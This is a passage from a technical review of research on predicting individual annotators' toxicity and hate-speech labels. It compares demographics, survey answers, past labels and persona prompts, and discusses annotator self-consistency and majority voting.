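Fleisig and colleagues report gains of 22 per cent in predicting individual ratings and 33 per cent in predicting variance. Both figures compare the last row with the first. The 33 per cent gain is measured against a weak baseline, because a text-only model gives every annotator the same prediction and so presumably predicts zero variance for every comment. A fairer baseline would predict the same typical variance for every comment.

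For members of the targeted group, the error in predicting individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error in predicting the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. These results depend on the list of targeted groups, which was exactly right for 58 of the 100 comments the researchers checked by hand and at least partly right for 81. A platform can use an estimate of the group's view to see where the group disagrees with the majority, but whose view should prevail is a separate question.

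Survey answers reduced the error as much as demographics did. A model with only three facts about each annotator (race, social media use and whether they consider toxic posts a problem) also had an error of 0.79. Dataset builders could therefore leave out questions about religion, sexual orientation or gender identity with little loss of accuracy compared with using the full set of demographics. They would still have to ask about race, and using the complete set of answers lowered the error further, to 0.69.

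Small differences between these models deserve little weight. Adding only gender to the text raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, although a model can in principle learn to ignore a feature that doesn't help.

The model may also have learned some people's habits from their descriptions. Fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so nearly every description identified a single person. The researchers split the data by comment, which allows the same person to appear in both training and test data. Adding explicit IDs made the model's predictions worse, but the format may be the reason, since Deng and colleagues also found that an ID written as text made BERT perform worse. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that gives each annotator an embedding, reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset.

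### Demographics, survey answers and past ratings

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, compared the different kinds of annotator information on the same data. They joined the annotator's details to the comment, converted the result into a list of numbers with one of two commercial OpenAI embedding models, and trained a small network to predict the rating. The table again gives the mean absolute error for individual ratings.

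| Information about the annotator | Smaller embedding model | Larger embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Past ratings | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Survey answers and past ratings | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Survey answers, past ratings and guessed demographics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Survey answers, past ratings and real demographics | 0.66 | 0.61 |

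On their own, demographics were less useful than survey answers or past ratings. When the model already had survey answers and past ratings, adding real demographics lowered the error by 0.01 with the smaller embedding model and by 0.08 with the larger one. But the larger model's results are erratic. For example, adding survey answers to past ratings increased its error from 0.66 to 0.69. Demographics again lowered the error by only 0.01 with the language models Mistral and GPT-3.5, which the researchers prompted instead of training.

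A separate model predicted the "guessed" demographics from the annotator's other answers, with 47 per cent accuracy for race and 63 per cent for gender. These guesses add no information to the other answers, so the improvement from 0.69 to 0.66 must come from noise or from a format that is easier for the model to use. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that researchers can predict ratings well without asking for demographics. They also warn that harmless-looking survey answers can reveal those demographics.

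### The ecological fallacy

Demographics add little to predictions of an annotator's label even though groups clearly differ. In an invented example, groups G and H each have 100 annotators, all judging posts of the same kind. Strict annotators call 90 per cent of the posts hateful, and lenient ones call 10 per cent hateful. G has 60 strict annotators and 40 lenient ones, while H has 40 strict and 60 lenient.

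G's members call the posts hateful 58 per cent of the time (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10), and H's members 42 per cent. With 200 annotators, a gap of 16 percentage points would be easy to detect. Here is how accurately a model could predict individual labels:

| What the model knows about the annotator | Best prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the same label for everyone | 50% |
| Group | "hateful" for G, "not hateful" for H | 58% |
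| Whether the person is strict | "hateful" if strict | 90% |
| Both | "hateful" if strict | 90% |

The model's accuracy rises by 8 points when it is given the annotator's group and by 40 when it is given the annotator's habit. Adding the group to the habit brings no further gain. Even without the habit, the group may not improve accuracy. If 80 people in G and 60 in H were strict, the groups would call the posts hateful 74 and 58 per cent of the time. The gap would still be 16 points, but "hateful" would be the best prediction for both groups, so adding the group wouldn't change any predictions.

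The ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950, is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In this example, 40 of the 100 people in the "stricter" group are lenient. Sap and colleagues found a racial difference in ratings, but the two groups' ratings overlap by a similar amount. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, there is only a 58 per cent chance that a randomly chosen Black worker would find the anti-Black posts more offensive than a randomly chosen white worker would.

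### Adding group layers to annotator heads

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's demographic group improves predictions once a model has learned about the individual. They used 5,002 annotators from Kumar's toxicity dataset, with about 22 labels each. The first version of their model had a separate output head for each annotator. The second added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads, so that all women, for example, shared one layer. The third, a control, kept the group layers but shuffled the annotators among the groups. They scored each version by macro F1 on individual labels.

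| Annotators | Heads only | With group layers | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences was significant, and layers for education and sexual orientation did no better. Where the group layers improved the score, as for the youngest annotators, control layers for shuffled, meaningless groups improved it just as much.

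The group layers are linear, and a linear layer followed by a linear head is equivalent to another linear head, so the layers can't represent any labelling habit that separate heads could not. They can help only by pooling data between members of a group, which should still be useful when each head learns from about 17 labels after the researchers set a quarter aside for testing. If women labelled much more like other women than like men, the layers should have helped somewhat.

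Orlikowski and colleagues point out that their 2023 experiment made a different comparison from the one in *Jury Learning*. Gordon's team compared a model that had both individual and group information with one that had only group information, whereas Orlikowski's team compared a model that had both with one that had only individual information. Both results fit the invented example, where adding individual information to a group-only model brings a large gain but adding group information to an individual-only model brings none. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect group layers to be more useful on posts about the groups in question, which this general toxicity dataset doesn't single out.

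### Profiles that identify one person

Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 on five datasets, covering offensive Reddit comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. The model received the text alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. They trained each version 30 times.

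When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in the training data, demographics improved macro F1 on all five datasets. Annotator IDs improved it much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone, and IDs, as expected, gave none.

To find out what the model had learned from demographics, the researchers compared annotators with a unique combination of attributes to annotators with a common one. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. Demographics improved predictions substantially for annotators with unique profiles, but the improvement was neither consistent nor substantial for those with common ones. A model that had learned how people of a certain background label posts should have improved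 more on the common profiles, since it had more data on them.

This weakens the case for Fleisig's model, whose annotator descriptions were nearly all unique. It isn't conclusive, because Orlikowski and colleagues used four demographic attributes and no attitudes, and attitudes had the largest correlations in Sap's data.

### A mixture of experts for demographic groups

Earlier models may have gained little from demographics because every group had to share the same network. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) propose DEM-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with as many experts (small networks inside the model) as there are demographic groups.

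The model joins embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into one vector, x. A gate computes a weight for each expert, p = softmax(Wx + b), and selects the two or three experts with the highest weights. Each selected expert f_j processes x, and a final layer turns the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ p_j f_j(x), into a rating. No expert is assigned to a group in advance, but extra terms in the loss discourage the gate from sending everything to one expert and encourage it to use different experts for different groups.

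Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other systems by mean absolute error. Annotators per profile is the number of annotators divided by the number of different combinations of attributes.

| Dataset | Annotators | Annotators per profile | Overlap of training and test annotators | Result of DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 17,172 | 6.8 | 40% | best for every attribute |
| Offensive comments | 262 | 1.5 | 92% | best for every attribute except race |
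| Doctor–patient conversations | 589 | 1.2 | 87% | best, or tied for gender |
| Politeness of emails | 506 | 1.7 | 91% | tied for gender and education |
| Chatbot safety | 123 | 2.6 | 85% | behind a fine-tuned Llama model |

In the offensive comments and the doctor–patient conversations, most annotators appear in both the training and test data, and few share a demographic profile. DEM-MoE also has an annotator embedding, so its lead on these datasets could come from learning individual annotators' labeling habits. The toxicity result gives more reason to think demographics help. That dataset has by far the smallest overlap between training and test annotators, and all unseen annotators receive the same default embedding, so the model can distinguish them only by their demographics. But the comparison doesn't isolate how much demographics contributed, because none of the five competing models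 is DEM-MoE with the demographics removed or shuffled.

The experts specialised by group, for example by race on the politeness data. The loss rewards such specialisation, so this is only weak evidence that the groups judge politeness differently.

They also argue that the model needs many labels per profile, citing 213 for toxicity and 44 for politeness. The politeness figure seems to come from a mix-up between two totals. The 3,718 emails have an average of 6.74 labels each, which works out to about 86 per profile. That is more than the roughly 74 per profile for the offensive comments, on which the model did better.

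### Individual labels and group averages

Groups may still be useful for predicting averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat each label as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the post, how the annotator's demographics shift that view, and a remainder peculiar to the individual. If the remainder has variance σ² and is independent between people, the expected squared error in predicting the average label of n people is

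model error + σ²/n.

Demographics can only reduce the first term. For a single label, the second term is large enough to hide the improvement. In the invented example, a model without group information predicts a 0.50 share of "hateful" labels for G, where the true share is 0.58. Its squared error on one label is 0.0064 + 0.2436 = 0.25. Adding group information removes the 0.0064, which reduces the error by under 3 per cent. For the average of 25 members of G, the second term shrinks to 0.0097, and the same information reduces the error by 40 per cent.

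Wang and colleagues tested language models on three datasets, with and without annotators' demographic profiles. The profiles barely changed the models' balanced accuracy on individual labels (the average of their accuracy on each class), which was 0.587 without them and 0.589 with them. But they reduced the models' squared error in estimating the whole population's view of a post from 0.191 to 0.132. No single attribute explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels on the same post. Pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

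Part of the population-level improvement may come from variation in the model's answers rather than knowledge of groups. Without demographics, a model has no reason to give different annotators different answers to the same post, so the average of its yes-or-no answers will tend to be near 0 or 1. Almost any variation between profiles would pull that average towards the middle, where the true share of yes answers lies for many posts. None of the three versions the researchers compared used shuffled profiles, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the real ones.

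### Testing demographics on unseen annotators

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) used shuffled profiles with Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. They split the dataset at random 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new annotators. For each split, they measured how much demographics improved the AUC, a score for how well a model ranks hateful labels above harmless ones (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

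With three labels ("hateful", "unclear" and "not hateful"), demographics tended to help more when the training annotators disagreed less (a correlation of −0.32 with training disagreement), when the test annotators disagreed more (0.26), when there were more training comments (0.24), and when more test profiles had already appeared in training (0.16). Cai and Zafarani caution that these conditions overlap and that the correlations don't show causes.

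On one favourable split of the data, real demographics raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled demographics gave 64.5. On an unfavourable split, the AUC was 92.3 with or without demographics. Demographics therefore carry some information about annotators who are not in the training data, but the improvement was small even on the favourable split.

The researchers then built a model that relies on demographics only when the text-only prediction is uncertain. It computes scores z from the text and a correction r from the text and the demographics, and outputs z + αr. The gate α is close to 0 when the text-only prediction is confident and rises towards 1 as that prediction becomes less certain. With the better of two encoders, this raised the AUC by 0.3 points on Measuring Hate Speech, where the test annotators were absent from the training data, and by 4.2 points on the offensive Reddit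 comments that Orlikowski and colleagues also used, where the test annotators had appeared in training.

That contrast would be expected if profiles partly work as IDs, but other differences between the datasets could also explain it. The Reddit set has only 1,050 training comments, and its builders chose comments that people disagree about. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary one condition at a time within a single dataset, and Kumar's toxicity data would be large enough. They could test the same model on annotators it has and hasn't seen in training, with real and shuffled profiles, and vary how many training annotators share each profile. Separately scoring comments that target the annotator's own group would show whether group differences are larger for those comments.

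If real profiles still give better predictions than shuffled ones for unseen annotators with common profiles, the model has learned something about groups. An advantage that remains only for annotators seen in training who have rare profiles means the model has learned to identify individual annotators. The same test could include survey answers about attitudes. None of these experiments separately measured how much those answers help predict the labels of unseen annotators.

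## Language models shown an annotator's past labels

An annotator's past labels predict their next label better than their demographics do. A general language model can use those past labels without further training, through in-context learning. A researcher puts some of the annotator's labelled posts into the prompt, adds a new post and has the model predict its label. Because the model's weights stay the same, adding a new annotator takes only a few labelled posts, with no need to train a head or an embedding for them.

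### A prompt for one annotator

Here is an invented prompt for annotator T from the section on embeddings, who labels insults to women hateful but not insults to immigrants.

```
Predict how this annotator will label the last post.
1 = hateful, 0 = not hateful.

Post: Women are too stupid to vote.
Label: 1

Post: Immigrants are too lazy to work.
Label: 0

Post: The bus was late again today.
Label: 0

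Post: Women should never be in charge.
Label:
```

The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns 0.72 to "1", 0.18 to "0", and the other 0.10 to words that aren't valid labels, the predicted probability that T would call the post hateful is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80.

A model that used only how often T chooses "hateful", one time in three, would probably answer 0. To answer 1, a model has to connect the new post with the earlier insult to women. Three examples are too few to rule out other explanations for T's labels, such as T simply objecting to the word "stupid".

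Researchers have tried three main versions of this method:

- The prompt contains only examples, as above, and the model has had no special training.
- The prompt contains a description of a person, called a persona, and no past labels. Cai and Zafarani, for instance, gave models a definition of hate speech, a line of "personal background" and the post, and asked for a 0 or a 1.
- Researchers first fine-tune the model on examples from many annotators, which gives it practice in inferring a person's habits, and then show it examples from the annotator in question.

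Value profiles, the written summaries of past labels described in the section on embeddings, are a middle ground between showing the model examples and giving it a persona. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) based each profile on seven offensive and seven inoffensive posts, all of them disputed.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, LeWiDi-2025, compared prompting with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries of 15 teams. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase (whether two questions mean the same thing) and inference (whether one sentence follows from another). None concerns harmful content, so success on them doesn't show that a method works on hate speech.

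Teams could predict each annotator's label, the distribution of labels on each item, or both. Two systems built on past labels, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, came first and second overall on both tasks. The table compares their errors on individual labels with those of twinhter, a team that fine-tuned a small BERT model. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, as a share of the rating scale.

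| Dataset | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Always the most frequent label | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 506 | 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 361 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Irony is the only one of the four with a yes-or-no label, like most hate speech data, and the gains there were small. A baseline that gave every annotator the most frequent label, regardless of the text, had an error of 0.316. The winner, Opt-ICL, had an error of 0.289, or 27 fewer mistakes per 1,000 predictions. No other team did significantly better than the baseline.

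On the two datasets with only four annotators, the small fine-tuned model did clearly better. It could learn from all roughly 400 labels from each annotator, whereas an Opt-ICL prompt had room for about 30. But each of these test sets has only 50 items, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Every annotator in the test data also appears in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for unseen annotators, where prompting should have its greatest advantage over heads and embeddings.

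### How Opt-ICL and DeMeVa work

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, in two stages. They first used more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary between people or by chance, then the competition's training data. For the second stage, they put a series of items and labels from one annotator in each training text. The model predicts the first label with no examples, the second with one, and so on, and training corrects only its errors on the labels. This is a form of meta-learning in which each annotator is a separate small task.

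Opt-ICL predicts an annotator's label from a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which contains the annotator's demographics and as many randomly chosen past labels as fit. For irony, about 16 of each annotator's 120 labelled exchanges fit. To predict the distribution of labels on an item, the system averages its predictions for the people who labelled it. On some datasets, it first mixes its single best guesses into those predictions.

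In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten past labels per annotator, without fine-tuning it, and compared two ways of choosing them. One picks items similar to the item to be labelled, with a penalty for items that resemble each other. The other keeps the annotator's labels in their usual proportions. The choice made little difference. On irony, the error was 0.294 with similar items and 0.300 with proportional ones.

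The choice of model made far more difference. With the same prompts, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 had errors between 0.375 and 0.399 on irony, worse than always predicting the most frequent label. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor support for some of the dataset's nine languages.

The models picked up individual habits. One annotator in the paraphrase task rated unrelated questions 0, where others chose negative numbers. The models tended to imitate this, and never predicted 0 for two colleagues who rarely used it. However, they often predicted unanimous agreement on items that looked straightforward. For example, in one exchange, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators labelled the reply ironic, though nothing in the post obviously invites irony.

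### Past labels against demographics

Sorensen and Choi removed one part of Opt-ICL at a time and measured the error on individual labels again.

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One past label instead of many | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No fine-tuning on the competition data | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
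| No fine-tuning at all | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Showing the model only one of the annotator's past labels raised the error on every dataset and almost doubled it on the paraphrase dataset. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on the irony dataset, and that difference was small. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add little once a model can identify the annotator.

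This setup may understate the value of past labels because it compares many with one rather than with none. It could also overstate how much the model learns about the person, because the examples also show how annotators in general use the scale. For sarcasm and irony, fine-tuning on thousands of labels from the same dataset should already have taught the model this general use, so most of the benefit probably comes from the annotator's own habits. This is less certain for paraphrase, which has only 1,600 training labels. Replacing the examples with another annotator's labels would separate the two effects, much as shuffling IDs does for annotator heads.

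Without the examples in the paraphrase prompts, the fine-tuned model's error rose from 0.119 to 0.216, even though the prompts also contained an annotator ID that it could have used to recall each person's habits from training. The model therefore made better use of labels in the prompt than of labels seen in training.

On irony, putting past labels in the prompt was not enough without fine-tuning. The 12-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.336 with about 16 past labels. A 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.312, barely below the baseline. The models used in the competition are well behind the best current ones, so these results don't show the limit of what prompting can do.

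Long prompts are slow to process. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours to predict 18,693 irony labels on one graphics processor, or about 4.5 seconds each. At that speed, predicting the labels of all 18 Gab annotators would take 81 seconds per post. Sorensen and Choi did little to optimise the speed, and caching the part of each prompt that stays the same would avoid much of the computation.

Choosing examples is also harder for hate speech because hateful posts are rare. If an annotator calls 10 per cent of posts hateful, a random set of 16 examples contains no hateful post 19 per cent of the time (0.9^16). A set of ten that keeps the annotator's usual proportions contains only one. A system for hate speech would probably need to pick hateful and borderline posts deliberately, and then keep the model from overestimating how often the annotator labels posts hateful.

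### Personas on harmful content

Most of the tests on harmful content use personas. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 label 1,120 tweets about Brexit and about 4,000 conversations in which users may have abused a chatbot. They wrote six personas for the tweets and eight for the conversations from what the datasets' creators had published about the annotators.

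The personas agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did. On the Brexit tweets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the humans and 0.81 for the personas. On the chatbot conversations, it was 0.65 and 0.91. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered the personas' agreement to 0.58 and 0.60. But the added disagreement came from randomness rather than differences of opinion, and when Sarumi and colleagues trained classifiers on the more random labels for the chatbot conversations, a text-only model's F1 fell from 83.1 to 64.6.

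The same experiment also shows that the personas differed little, since knowing which persona had produced a label didn't help predict it. Adding the annotator's ID raised F1 by 9 points on the human labels of the Brexit tweets (see the section on embeddings), but lowered it from 72.2 to 69.4 on the personas' labels.

Sarumi and colleagues then looked for the persona that best matched each human annotator. Seven of the eight chatbot annotators were closest to the same persona, "Olivia, a female and white british person". Sarumi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 contains a few prototypes that each represent several people. But five of the eight personas are white women from Britain, described in almost the same words apart from their first names. These descriptions are too similar to distinguish the real annotators, and small chance differences could determine which persona matches best.

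The Brexit prompt asked whether a tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit", although the dataset concerns hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. This difference may explain some of the mismatch with human labels.

Other persona studies give little reason to expect much better results. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding more attributes can reduce a model's agreement with human annotators. Agreement on toxicity was already low without any demographics, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.28 for five models. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) used Myers–Briggs personality types as personas and found that they changed models' hate speech labels, but the changed labels are not necessarily closer to what people of those types would choose.

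Personas that draw on past behaviour have produced a more encouraging result. CINEMETRIC, a system in the *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2025), matches each annotator to a film character by demographics and labelling habits, and a language model then plays that character. It predicted toxicity ratings more accurately than the researchers' baselines. Because the matching uses both demographics and labelling habits, the result doesn't show how much the past labels contributed.

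### Built-in notions of toxicity

Instructions may fail because a language model already learned a notion of toxicity in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on six toxicity datasets, each with its own definition. They first gave the models only the name of the task, then added the dataset's definition, a few labelled examples, or both.

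The added information corrected only 34.8 per cent of the models' initial errors. The researchers had asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Prompts corrected 51.8 per cent of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8 per cent of those made above 90. Giving the models examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider corrected just 18.7 per cent by the third round.

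Giving the models the right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. Some wrong definitions did nearly as well, and a hate speech definition borrowed from another dataset did slightly better, at 82.6. The models did use the wrong definitions, since narrow ones made them label fewer posts toxic and broad ones made them label more. The models' confidence stayed between 85 and 91 throughout, so a platform couldn't use it to detect that a model was applying the wrong policy.

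Casanova and colleagues report that Mistral Small was the easiest model both to correct and to mislead. Given a definition from a dataset of hateful tweets, it fixed 73.7 per cent of its errors, but it also changed up to 21.0 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Since its initial accuracy was 78 per cent, at those rates it would fix about 16 answers in every 100 and spoil about 16 others.

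The researchers measured a model's built-in notion of toxicity by asking it what makes content toxic and comparing the wording of its answer with each dataset's definition. Among models tested on the same dataset, those whose answers were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41). A platform could run this check before paying for any labels.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about individual annotators. The correct answers were the datasets' merged labels, some of which are probably mistakes that no instruction should make a model reproduce. The examples were four random posts rather than a series labelled by one annotator. If a model keeps to its built-in notion of toxicity despite a dataset's definition, it may do so even more with an unusual annotator, whose labels contradict that notion more often. Fine-tuning on many annotators' labels, as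 in Opt-ICL, might reduce this tendency, but the LeWiDi-2025 data can't show whether it does for toxicity.

### Estimating a group's average judgement

Language models do better at predicting how a whole group would judge a post. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by about 55 women and 54 men, and added about 15 ratings per comment from non-binary people. They asked models what percentage of a group would find each comment toxic and compared the estimates with the real percentages. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

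That is a lower bar than it may seem. The average of n women's labels has an expected squared error of σ²/n, as in the previous section, and σ² is p(1 − p) if a share p of women find the comment toxic. At p = 0.7, that gives the following:

| Women asked | Expected squared error | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 6 |

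An estimate that is typically off by 20 to 26 points would be as accurate as one computed from three to five labels on such a comment. Many datasets have only three to five labels per post, so adding a model's estimate could still help.

This variation between people also makes a group's average easier to predict than one person's label. A model that correctly predicts that 70 per cent of women will choose a given label will still be wrong about the other 30 per cent, unless it has information about each woman, such as her past labels.

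Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k,

where μ is the estimates' shared bias, V is the variance of a single estimate around that bias, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Women's own labels have no bias as a measure of women's views, but V is large, so a small sample gives a poor estimate. A language model has some bias, but gives nearly the same answer each time, so V is small. It wins when labels are few. As k grows, the human average keeps improving, while asking the same model again hardly helps.

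The researchers also asked people to estimate the percentages. A single model estimate was more accurate than one person's estimate for all three groups, even when the person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many others would find a comment toxic.

A model can predict group averages with low error and still be unable to tell groups apart, since groups agree about most comments. Amin and colleagues therefore compared the predicted difference between two groups on each comment with the real difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people judging their own group, which is not a significant gap. For men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31, while three of the models scored between 0.05 and 0.08. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, models' errors grew as the target group narrowed from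 college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latina women. But several models estimated the views of young men with little education better than those of young people in general.

Some of the estimates got worse when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Amin and colleagues found the likely cause in the written reasoning, where the models began to judge whether a comment met the definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic. For a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42 per cent of them would find it toxic, when 89 per cent actually did.

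On comments rated by non-binary people, this shift lowered the estimates, which made them more or less accurate depending on where a model started. The true average share was 63 per cent. A smaller Qwen3 model had estimated 79 per cent without reasoning, so the shift brought it closer. Qwen3 32B had started at 61 per cent and moved further away. The researchers inspected only some of the written steps, so their explanation is preliminary.

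Other forms of extra computation can also help. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a LeWiDi-2025 team that asked a language model the same question many times. Averaging the answers or taking a vote improved the predictions, but selecting the single best answer, a technique from mathematics, did not.

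## Telling difference of opinion from annotator error

Training on every individual label keeps minority opinions, but it also keeps slips, misreadings and random clicks. A majority vote removes some of these errors along with some minority opinions. The better choice of training data depends on whether annotators disagree because their opinions differ or because they don't report their opinions reliably.

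One label from each person isn't enough to tell a difference of opinion from an error, so researchers need repeated labels, either from the same person or from people who presumably share a view.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label 50 items from each of four datasets, then label the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed all the labelling.

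| Task | Two annotators agree | An annotator agrees with their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference between sentences | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The workers contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. In an earlier hate speech study by some of the same researchers, self-consistency was almost the same, at 74.5 per cent.

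Removing a few careless workers would not have helped much. Individual self-consistency ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3.1 points with 200 items per worker. All the workers also had perfect approval records on the platform.

The figure probably overstates inconsistency on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose items that the original annotators had disagreed about. Some of the contradictions may also be changes of mind rather than errors. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators became less self-consistent as the time between labels grew. Few datasets allow researchers to check self-consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics, and one of the 56 concerned abusive language.

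### Sorting disagreements by cause

Annotators may contradict themselves because a post is hard to judge, not because they are careless. Plank counts an annotator's uncertainty as a source of legitimate variation, along with ambiguous texts and real differences of opinion.

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, proposed a taxonomy of reasons for disagreement and applied it to offensive language. According to Xu and Jurgens, the taxonomy has four categories (sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity), and subjectivity was the most common. That supports keeping individual labels. But the categories describe texts, so whoever applies them has to infer from a post why other people disagreed about it.

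Difference of opinion is hard to tell reliably from annotator error. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to infer why annotators disagree by checking whether each one labels the same post the same way twice. If annotators disagree with each other but each repeats their own label, the post should be subjective. If they also contradict their own labels, the post should be ambiguous or difficult, or the labels poor. By this rule, 18 per cent of the offensive-language items were subjective and 30 per cent ambiguous. Two postdoctoral researchers then read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Agreement between the two on the offensive tweets was low (kappa 0.26), and across the four tasks their classifications had no significant relation to the measured annotator agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate their theory.

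The measurements were also noisy. With 16 people, a single post's self-consistency has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so chance will have put many posts in the wrong category.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Inconsistency limits how well any model can predict individual labels. Suppose an annotator has a stable view of each post and reports it with probability q, independently each time. Two reports match if both are faithful or both are wrong, which happens with probability

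q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.75 gives q = (1 + √0.5)/2 ≈ 0.854. Even a model that predicted every annotator's view perfectly would therefore match only about 85 per cent of their labels. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a text-only model matched about 75 per cent of the labels in the dataset these offensive tweets came from. If the rest of that dataset were equally hard to label consistently, the model's accuracy could rise by at most about 10 percentage points.

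The 85 per cent figure holds only if q is the same for every post. If annotators are perfectly consistent on half of the posts and choose between the two labels at random on the other half, self-consistency is still 75 per cent, but the best possible model is right only 75 per cent of the time. Other mixtures with the same self-consistency put the best possible accuracy between 75 and 85 per cent.

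A model could predict an annotator's labels better than the annotator's self-consistency suggests, for two reasons. Labels given in one sitting may reflect the same mood or temporary threshold, which a model trained on some of them could learn but a two-week retest would count as inconsistency. Also, a person who misunderstood the guidelines in the same way both times gives consistent but mistaken labels, and a model can learn the misunderstanding.

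### When a vote helps

Voting works well when annotators share a view. If three people each misreport it independently with probability e = 0.146, the majority label is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³ = 0.058. With five such annotators, that probability falls to 0.025.

The result is very different if two of the three annotators think a post is harmless and the third thinks it is hateful. The table shows how often each annotator's own label and the majority vote would misstate what that annotator thinks.

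| Annotator | Error of own label | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three share a view | 14.6% | 5.8% |
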